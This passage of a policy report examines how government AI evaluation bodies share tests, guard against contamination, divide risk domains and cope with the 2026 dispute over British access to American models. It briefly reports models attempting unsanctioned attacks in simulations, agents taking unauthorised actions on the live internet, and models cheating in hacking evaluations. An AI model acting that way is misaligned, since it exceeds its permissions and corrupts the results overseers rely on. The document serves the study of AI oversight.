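This advice is sound, but following it takes staff time. The members left open which steps a poorer evaluator may skip, and whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. These are probably the two most important questions for bodies with unequal budgets.

### The costly work outside its scope

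The document covers automated tests that already exist, mostly questions and answers that software or another model can mark. It excludes:

- tests of agents;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than without it;
- assessments that need specialists to judge professional work;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
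- open-world evaluations, a newer field;
- the building of new tests;
- the interpretation of results.

Testing agents involves large costs outside that scope. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports which tasks models could finish when given increasing amounts of computing. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. One simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded until the limit was raised to at least 30 million tokens.

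The token limit had a large effect on the headline result. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the limit in the Network's July 2025 exercise, the best recent models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could reliably do tasks that take about 14 hours. A government can follow the written method perfectly on a question-and-answer test without paying for any of this kind of work.

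Other excluded work needs people more than computing. An uplift study needs volunteers, supervision and a comparison group. Interpreting results requires specialists who can explain whether a given score on hacking puzzles is a reason to warn banks. The restriction is still sensible for a first document, because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. But the document is of limited use for dividing work, because it standardises the part that small bodies could most easily have done without it.

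Members plan to turn to agents next. Singapore released a starter kit for testing agents in October 2026, after consulting government agencies and more than 20 companies. Chee describes checks on which tools an agent used, what information it read, and whether it stayed within its permissions. The kit should help companies that deploy agents start their own tests, but it does not replace running a dangerous model with a budget of 50 million tokens.

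Some tests will remain local however good the shared methods become. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use a finished product, with its own data, filters and tools. A general model may invent a historical fact, while a shop's chatbot may invent a refund policy. Testers can share the procedure for finding such errors, but somebody has to know the shop's real policy to recognise a false one. The paper also acknowledges that results from different products are hard to compare.

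### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing a test lets others check it but can also ruin it. Once the questions are on the internet, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not (this is called contamination), and a high score is then weak evidence of ability. Some test writers put a distinctive line of text, called a "canary string", in their files so that others can detect copies in training data, but finding a copy doesn't make the test reliable again. Publishing tests on biological weapons or hacking carries a more serious risk, because someone may learn how to do harm from a good set of questions and answers.

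The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators share information by default, except for dangerous material, methods of attack and questions that would contaminate future models. If they keep a dataset secret, they should still explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish harmless examples. They should also report the aim, method, model settings, uncertainty and any conflict of interest. In the paper's example of why uncertainty matters, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

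The amount disclosed depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, developers get the details they need to fix a weakness, and trusted bodies, including the Network's members, may get sensitive material under controls. Canada could therefore send Kenya a method for breaking a model's safeguards without publishing it. But the Canadian paper lets the evaluator who holds the material decide whether to share it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed similar discretion for the British and American institutes, which would share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

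The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes keeping a large part of each test set unpublished to guard against contamination, and suggests that the Network's members could hold it. If a model scored 80% on the published questions and 55% on hidden ones of the same difficulty, the gap would suggest that it learned the published ones in training. The institute does not say whether members would share one hidden set or each keep their own. The table compares these two options with full publication.

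| | Public set | Set shared among members | Set with a single holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | One builder pays and others use it free, but somebody must replace it when it leaks | Members can split the cost of building it, but each must protect its copy | The holder pays for everything |
| **Leakage** | Very likely to reach training data; unsuitable for dangerous material | Each extra holder adds a risk | Lowest, while the holder is careful |
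| **Checkability** | Anyone can find a mistake or repeat the test | Members can, outsiders can't | Others must trust the holder |

The British institute's private hacking tasks are an example of the last kind. A partner can read the published scores but can't look for broken puzzles, as the analysts did with the public sets in July 2025. Sharing among members is a reasonable compromise for moderately sensitive tests. For the most dangerous biological questions, limiting access probably matters more than letting more people check them.

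Even when only one body holds a test, it may have to reveal the questions to the company it is testing. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the questions are normally sent there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing protect evaluators' secrets poorly. A body can avoid the problem with open-weight models by running them on its own computers. For closed models, it needs either technical protection or a promise from the developer not to keep or train on the questions, and a small institute may struggle to get either.

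### The same blind spot everywhere

If ten governments ran the same test suite and all found a model safe, their results would be weaker evidence than they seem, because all ten evaluations would share the same flaws. A task missing from the suite would go untested everywhere, and a judge model that wrongly marked fraudulent content in Telugu as safe would do so in every laboratory. If the settings were also identical, a token limit that was too low would make the model look safer than it is in all ten evaluations.

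Common software carries less of this risk than common tasks. A fault in Inspect could affect many users, but hundreds of contributors can look for it, and one correction reaches every user. Repeating some runs in Moonshot would also help expose software faults, but it would not reveal that a topic was missing from the common tasks. Mobile-money fraud, for example, entered the July 2025 exercise because Kenya wrote tasks about it.

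The Network's document recommends varied questions and suggests considering more than one judge. Both help within a single suite. It would be better protection for each body to run a common core, so that scores are comparable, and then add tasks its partners haven't seen. This takes more resources than copying one suite, and some of the added tasks will be poor. But adding tasks would also make it harder for developers to train for the test, a danger the Canadians associate with overly rigid standards.

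### Who builds and who pays

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four ways to produce a test. A government institute can build it alone, hire outside experts to help, fund someone else to build it, or leave it to the AI companies. Companies have the skill and the access, but they profit from a lenient test. Building it in government protects secrets and independence but is expensive. Grants bring in more ideas, though the institute has less control over quality.

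Who should handle a test depends on the danger, secrecy and access involved. For a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, the authors recommend government institutes, because the work may need classified knowledge and deep access to the model. An uplift study using unclassified biology could go to several funded groups, and companies might also have to build their own versions. The authors expect such a study to be fairly cheap to develop. That seems right for designing the study, but less so for running it with enough people to get a clear answer. They would also have outside groups handle hacking tests that need no special access.

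Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes in countries with leading AI companies could specialise in tests that need the most access, and perhaps run the most critical ones on behalf of other countries. This would spare a small country the largest costs, but that country could not test the model itself or reproduce the conclusion it was given.

Britain currently pays for much of the shared material, and others use it free. Jay, who led technology and standards for Inspect Evals, wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had contracted Arcadia Impact to maintain that library. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it. If British funding ended, partners could keep using Inspect itself, because the licence in the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lets anyone copy and change the code, but they would have to find programmers to keep it working. They would have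 no such right to the institute's private tests.

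## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

Evaluation bodies can't use shared software and test sets on an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. The Telegraph reported a reversal within weeks.

### How voluntary access worked

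The British and American bodies published their first joint results on 19 November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic received the findings before the release. The two bodies planned together more than they tested together. They ran "separate but complementary tests", and only the Americans published their biology results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The two bodies then tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they ran independent tests, helped each other with methods and interpretation, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release.

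This duplicated some work, but neither body relied on the other, so if OpenAI had denied one of them access, the other could have continued. Assigning all the biology to one and all the hacking to the other would have taken less work, but if either had then lost access, its whole subject would have gone untested.

Access came to include more than early use of a model. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, and internal security information. The researchers' findings led the company to change its defences.

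*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), by the British institute (AISI), provides a later example. AISI tested the OpenAI model before release with its filters against hacking switched off, using scenarios simulated by other AI models so that no real systems could be damaged. GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. An ordinary customer couldn't run this test because OpenAI leaves the filters on for customers.

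### Tighter American control in the summer

The American government also wanted early access. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. In June President Trump ordered a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

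The administration also put an export control order on Anthropic that month, and the company pulled its Mythos and Fable models, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (CNN). The administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

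By August, sources were telling CNBC that the White House decided which organisations could use the most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But a company that had pulled two products in June had good reason to feel obliged to comply with a request in September.

### September and October 2026

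Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It shares an underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.1 but lets vetted researchers do hacking and biology work that the public version blocks. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK AI Security Institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations and promised to work with the US government on wider access "as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company gave no reason for leaving Britain out.

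The British government avoided a public quarrel. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

On 24 September Politico reported the White House request and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. It cited two unnamed sources, one a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems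 before partners received the models. The administration official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test these either, though neither company had confirmed this. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, did acknowledge that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

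The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The institute would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The next day, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately answered questions about the change.

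The reversal is therefore less certain than the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that access had returned after 17 days, but their source was the same Telegraph story, and the 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

Some later evidence comes from AISI's own *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Published on 1 December, it reports hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and two older OpenAI models, again with the safeguards off. OpenAI almost certainly helped, since outsiders can't normally remove those safeguards. But it could have helped after the release, and the tests provide no evidence about Anthropic.

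It is also uncertain whether the White House caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that it did, and calls the White House's request an order. Politico said more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. The press accounts don't date the request, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back. Ticong also points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 when that model, too, was limited to selected American organisations.

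The July accident at the British institute may have contributed. The testers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic later paused some outside hacking evaluations while it tightened its controls. But American pressure seems the more likely explanation, because Anthropic mentioned the US government in its announcement.

### The case for reviewing first

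The American request had a sensible security rationale. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software may find some in American banks and government networks, whose owners need time to fix those weaknesses before more people get the model. The British institute's results support this worry. In April an early version of Mythos became the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Each extra organisation with access is also another place where someone could misuse the model, and July's accident showed that testing can do damage too.

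Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thinks any British strategy that relies on the country's AI institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October report is some evidence against that, but much could change in two years.

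These arguments justify a short head start much better than an open-ended delay. British and American organisations use much of the same software, so finding a weakness in London may help defenders in New York. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations while the British institute waited, so the number of organisations with access can't have been the only concern.

The time Britain has left after the American review matters more than who goes first. If a company shares a model 30 days before release, a 10-day American review leaves Britain 20 days, but a 30-day review leaves it none, even though nobody has formally refused it access. The American body's budget is small, so its review could be slow. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that the British institute has more capacity overall, and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

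### Assigning a task that needs someone else's permission

Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If the Network had agreed in August 2026 that this institute would test unreleased models for hacking ability and that the other members would rely on its results, they would have had no result for Mythos 5.1 when it came out, even though Britain had the staff and the tests. Canada and Japan couldn't have tested the model instead without access of their own, and after leaving the subject to Britain, they might also have had nobody able to do the work.

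The other members could not have relied on the American body, the obvious substitute, because its own government had made the request and the body had stopped publishing its research by November. One government could therefore have cut them off from both of their likely sources.

A plan for dividing the work can reduce this risk. Two bodies could each keep their own agreement with each developer, as in 2024, though that didn't help against a request from the developers' own government. The body responsible for a task should also tell its partners immediately when it loses access. Otherwise they may take its silence to mean that it tested the model and found nothing alarming.

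### Goodwill, agreements and law

Companies voluntarily gave Britain deep access quickly, because they get expert testing in return. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Getting that power would take new legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, complained that an institute in this position "has no teeth". In September, even a company willing to share its model might have held back to avoid trouble with its own government.

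An agreement between governments could deal with that problem directly. The United States could promise, for example, to finish its reviews within ten days and then leave companies free to share. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on testing AI together in April 2024, but it was not a binding treaty and didn't prevent the request. An agreement without the United States would do less, since Britain's partnership with Canada can't give it access to a Californian company's model. Governments could also bargain over access. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it changed its approach to online speech. If officials took up that idea, an evaluation body could lose access over a dispute unrelated to its work.

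The European Union has put access into law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which can use the following powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access for this, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
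- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The powers to demand access and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, a month before Mythos 5.1 came out. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

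The Act would still be an uncertain remedy for what happened to Britain. It does not require developers to submit each model for official tests before release. It applies to models on the European market, so Anthropic could argue that a model offered only to American organisations falls outside it. The AI Office could reply that the public Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model. If Washington also imposed export controls, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and leaving the European market.

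So far Europe has obtained access to Mythos by negotiation. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The legal powers belong to a different body and were only weeks old, so ENISA's reliance on negotiation doesn't show that they fail.

European rules may also encourage outside testing without an official demand. In its account of the tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes bringing in external evaluators under the framework it uses to comply with the EU's Code of Practice and a Californian law. It uses their findings in its launch decisions. But the company engages these evaluators itself, and this arrangement is weaker than a public body's right to insist on a test.

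Article 78 limits what the AI Office can pass on. It protects trade secrets and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries only under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The British institute might not qualify because it isn't a regulator.

Britain has not announced a comparable law. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill on 12 October, but these concerned how critical infrastructure companies report AI-related breaches and would not give the institute any testing rights.

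### What Britain and America could pass to other members

Even when access is secure, the bodies that have it must decide what to tell the others. For any information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr proposed asking whether it could contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or threaten national security. Under this proposal, Britain and America should share the information with the Network if both answers are clearly no, and normally withhold it if either is clearly yes. They should decide unclear cases individually.

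| Class | What it contains | Risk in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Low |
| "Gray area" | Early research, test results once a model is out, risk forecasts, detailed test methods | Methods may teach attackers how to bring out dangerous abilities; forecasts may give them a reason to steal a model; results may annoy developers |
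| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Rivals may gain from leaks; incident reports may show thieves a way in; companies may stop cooperating |

Britain and America might still share the last class with a particular ally. Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much risks creating common blind spots.

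The scheme guards against leaks, but it denies the other members the information they would need most. A government that wants to warn its banks before a launch needs results before the launch, and those are in the class that Britain and America would keep to themselves. Developers could partly solve this by agreeing in advance that a short summary, without test questions or methods, goes to all members on release day. Members would still learn late, but at the same time as everyone else instead of months afterwards.

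Thurnherr treated Britain and America as a pair with privileged access and cautioned that they might lose it. In September 2026 the White House applied the same reasoning to Britain, treating early access to American models as too sensitive to share with an ally.

### What a body can test without permission

Open-weight models can be tested without any of these permissions. The Network used one, Llama 3.1 405B, in its pilot. According to NIST, the experts met weekly and knew that at least two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy, but they wanted practice in working together more than new results.

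An evaluation body that runs a model on its own machines can do things that one that relies on access from OpenAI usually can't. It can retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what a determined criminal could get from it. It can also study the model's internal workings, or repeat a test on the same version a year later. Partners can use identical copies, which makes it much easier to find out why two laboratories got different scores.

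The American security review applies only to closed models, not open-weight ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That policy could change, but nobody can recall the open-weight models that testers around the world have already downloaded.

Hardware can still be a barrier. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Smaller models need much less, so a new institute could start with those.

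Testing open models also can't replace early access to closed ones. It can't show whether the filters and monitoring around a closed product work, and by the time testers find a danger in an open model, the model is already available to anyone. Open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only some months, so testing a new closed model also warns governments what criminals may soon be able to download. If the British institute loses access again, the bodies that specialise in open models will lose that warning too.

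## Proposals to divide the work by risk domain

If evaluation bodies specialised by risk domain, one might cover hacking, another biological weapons and a third fraud, and each would share its findings with the rest. Several think tanks suggested versions of this in 2024, before the Network's first meeting. The Network still has no formal scheme, though its members have informally specialised to some extent.

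### What the proposals would assign to whom

In the months after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments agreed to create the Network, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that countries might one day divide the work by geography or by theme, but it named no roles. *Safer together*, which members of the nonprofit The Future Society wrote for the same site that November, gave the example of some institutes focusing on responding to AI incidents and others on technical tests. Its main argument was that institutes that all try to do everything will compete for the same few experts. It also warned that relying too much on a partner in a critical area could be very damaging, because a political shift or a diplomatic quarrel might end the cooperation. The White House request of September 2026 has made that warning look like the strongest part of the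 article.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, sorted countries by how developed their work was. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they proposed three tiers:

- Core members, which have an established institute, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. In return they would host meetings and keep strong cybersecurity.
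- Associate members, whose work on AI safety is just beginning, would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but wouldn't vote.
- Observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, would advise particular groups.

Members would divide the work within working groups, which they would ideally join according to their expertise and comparative advantage. Some groups would be permanent, and others would last for one project, such as building a particular test. A common fund could pay for members that couldn't afford to take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and perhaps later follow a formula based on national income. Institutes whose governments already share intelligence might keep methods for testing national security risks among themselves. Adan, Guest and Araujo also advised against giving the whole Network pre-deployment access. They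 thought that companies cooperated with Britain and the United States largely because the companies were located there and exposed to pressure from those governments, and that the Network had no such leverage.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it "premature" to assign specific responsibilities when most institutes were only months old. It suggested that America, Britain and Singapore could carry more of the work for the time being, while members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways. In the long run, each member's influence should match the time, money and expertise it puts in.

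None of these proposals settles who would test for biological weapons, or what happens if that body stops. They also reward contributions with influence, which gives governments a reason to invest but leaves a body with little money little say over which dangers count. How much say it has depends on what counts as a contribution. CSIS included expertise as well as money, so Kenya's knowledge of mobile-money fraud should earn it some influence, though a budget is much easier to measure.

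Both think tanks also expected the United States to be one of the leaders, and Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested that it and Britain would probably hold the permanent seats in a small secretariat. The United States then did not take part in the third joint exercise and stopped publishing its research. A scheme that assigns the leading roles permanently could leave a member that has lost interest in one of them.

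### What governments have done

Countries partly specialised in the joint exercises without any formal plan. Britain led on hacking, and Singapore led on languages and fraud. Together they held six of the eight lead roles in the three exercises that Adan and colleagues studied, while Japan and the United States held one each. This fits what CSIS expected of Britain and Singapore. Australia, which CSIS had placed among the more specialised contributors, later ran hacking tests alongside Britain.

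Outside those exercises, Britain still works on a broad range of risks. In October 2026 alone, AISI published work on biological AI tools and on why an AI agent had misbehaved during a hacking test. Other governments focus more narrowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that public evaluators often concentrate on risks that match national priorities and existing security expertise. If every government follows its own priorities, several may work on hacking while none covers a less prominent risk.

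Some bodies have deliberately worked on the same risk. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models, according to AISI. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives the example of South Korea and Singapore, which jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. Putting two teams on one subject takes more resources than specialising, but it lets each team check the other's work.

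Britain has also signed agreements with individual partners. In May 2026, it agreed with Australia to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. The renewed partnership with Canada, announced on 13 October, is more detailed. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and test methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

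The announcement comes closest to dividing roles when it credits Canada with strength in research and Britain with expertise in testing, but it puts neither country in charge of a risk domain. Its most concrete promise is that sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This resembles the IAPS advice on national security methods and has the same drawback, since six of the Network's ten members are outside the alliance.

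### A budget for four bodies

An invented example shows why a small body might want to specialise. Four bodies have yearly budgets of 60, 10, 8 and 4 units, and there are four risk domains. Entering a domain costs 6 units, which pay for specialists, test suites and secure machines. Testing costs another half a unit per model, so a full team testing eight models costs 10 units.

| | Each body alone | Last two pool their money | First body gives away 8 units |
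|---|---|---|---|
| **First (60)** | four domains, 20 left | four domains, 20 left | four domains, 12 left |
| **Second (10)** | one domain | one domain | one domain |
| **Third (8)** | none in full | one domain, shared with the fourth | one domain, with 2 units of help |
| **Fourth (4)** | none | one domain, shared with the third | one domain, with 6 units of help |
| **Domains with a second team from outside the first body** | 1 | up to 2 | up to 3 |

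Alone, the third body could enter a domain but would have money left to test only four of the eight models, and the fourth couldn't enter one at all. Together they have 12 units, which is enough to give one domain a second team with 2 units left over.

The table uses "up to" because the second body and the pooled team might choose the same domain. If both choose hacking because it is in the news, hacking will have three teams and each of the other domains only one. Avoiding this requires only an agreement about who does what, and it is probably the easiest benefit for a plan covering the whole Network to achieve.

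The richest body can buy more variety by giving some of its money to other bodies. For 8 units, it gets outside teams in three domains, and its remaining 12 units would pay for a second team of its own in the fourth domain. But the fourth body would then depend on the richest for more than half of its team's cost, and might hesitate to contradict it. A common fund like the one Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed would make this dependence less direct.

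High entry costs create most of the pressure to specialise. If shared software and public test suites cut the cost of entry from 6 units to 3, the third body could cover a whole domain by itself, and the fourth could enter one and test two models. AISI's free tool, optstop, can also reduce running costs by continuing tests where the result is uncertain and stopping them where the estimate is already precise enough.

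However, a body that specialises in hacking evaluations will have to keep building harder tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network the British institute had built. A small body may have the resources to enter the domain but not to stay in it.

### The price of a single specialist

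A single team per domain is the cheapest arrangement, but nobody is then in a position to notice what that team misses. Suppose that a team has a probability p of missing a real danger. For two teams with the same p, the probability that both miss it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two teams' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one team doesn't change the other's chance of missing the same danger, and 1 if they always miss the same dangers. The first term, p², is the chance that both teams miss a danger if their misses are unrelated. The second term adds the shared misses that come from flaws they have in common.

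If each team misses a danger 20% of the time, two independent teams both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Out of 100 dangerous models, the first team would miss 20. For the same money, a second team would catch 16 of those if its misses were independent of the first team's, but only 8 if they were correlated at 0.5.

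Nobody has measured this correlation for AI evaluators, but two teams that share a test suite should expect it to be high. Thurnherr thought some duplication could be valuable in a young field, and that a shared strategy may be hard to correct once several partners adopt it.

Hiring a second team isn't always the best choice. If spending another 10 units on the first team would cut its misses from 20% to 10%, that would be a better use of the money than a second team whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. Two teams also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 19% of harmless models. A government that acts on every alarm will delay some harmless models, but if it waits until both teams agree, it will lose most of the protection it paid for.

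### When the specialist has to stop

Even an excellent single team can be out of action when its partners need it. The clearest case so far is the British institute's accident with AI agents on the live internet. On 28 July 2026, staff stopped all related evaluations within an hour of the first alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests and disclosed the accident in August. It was not ready to resume most of its evaluation work until around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

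In those two months, several of its teams tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring of tests, and reconsidered their test designs, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A small institute with one hacking team and no such agency to help it could easily have needed longer.

The institute continued some testing during the pause, including an examination of GPT-6 Astra in early September. But Claude Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause, on 1 September, so even if Anthropic had provided the model, the institute might not have been able to run its most dangerous hacking tests on it right away.

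Stopping was the right decision, and a division of labour should make such decisions easier. A specialist whose nine partners have no other source of results will feel pressure to continue unsafe tests or restart too soon. A reserve team at one of the partners would relieve some of that pressure. In the budget example, a reserve team that tests only two models a year to stay in practice costs 7 units instead of 10. The saving is small because most of the money goes on entry, but a partner might accept the cost for one or two of the most serious risks.

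### Which domains suit a small body

A small body should look for domains in which it already has resources that others would have to acquire. Local languages and local fraud are the obvious examples, as Kenya's tasks showed. A small body can also test whether agents leak private data, because testers can simulate the tools and don't need secret knowledge. A country could specialise in the AI products that its hospitals or tax offices use, although its partners would learn less from the results.

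Biological and chemical weapons are a much harder domain. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that some tests involving national security may be open only to government bodies with permission to handle sensitive information. In February 2025 the British government announced that its institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence (SecurityInformed, 2025). A new institute can't create a laboratory like that just by hiring people. But an institute's size is a poor guide to what else its government owns, so a small institute in a country with a good biological defence laboratory may have more to offer here than a richer institute in a country without one.

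Parts of these domains are still open to outsiders. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. It tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data made the models safer. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. A small institute with good university biologists could do similar research on models that anyone can download, although it would have to think carefully about what to publish.

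Hacking falls in between. A beginner can run public puzzles cheaply, but long simulated attacks require large computing budgets and, since July 2026, much stricter security. A small body could therefore take on a narrow part of the domain, such as checking public puzzles for faults, and leave the simulated attacks to a partner.

France's institute, INESIA, has written advice for evaluators who can't afford to run every test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* summarises its main principle, which is to prioritise tests whose results would inform a decision. A government that can order phone companies to block a type of payment fraud has a good reason to test for that fraud. It has less reason to pay for a biological weapons score if none of its officials would act on it.

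This rule is sensible for one institute, but if ten institutes applied it separately, each might decide that some other government was better placed to act on a grave danger, and then nobody would test for it. The Network would have to compare all ten lists of priorities to find the gaps.

Experts from the EU AI Office and other institutions propose a related test in a policy article in *Science*, summarised in AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). They ask whether an evaluation is suitable for its purpose and necessary, and then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. By these criteria, a small body thinking of repeating a long hacking test would first ask whether the test is relevant to the attacks its country's banks face, and then whether a less demanding check of a partner's records would be enough. If it still wanted to go ahead, it would weigh the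 burden against what a second result would add, which would depend largely on how correlated the two teams are.

### Judging a specialist's findings

The most serious objection to specialisation is that a state may lose the ability to judge what it is told. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, describes this problem. It recommends putting scarce expertise into one independent body because dozens of police forces can't each build their own, but admits that that body may become the only one able to assess its own evaluations.

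The same could happen between countries. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. An official who has never run such a test may not think to ask whether a high score came from skill or from cheating, or how many tokens the testers allowed before recording a failure. If the specialist makes a mistake, that official will probably pass it on to ministers.

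This objection applies mainly to bodies with mid-sized budgets, which could either keep a modest team in a domain or close it and trust a partner. If such a body closed its team and later wanted it back, its former staff would have found other jobs and it would have to pay the cost of entry again. The objection matters less for the largest and smallest bodies in the budget example. The first body covers every domain and hardly needs to rely on anyone. The fourth can't test anything alone, so it would lose no current skill by relying on a specialist.

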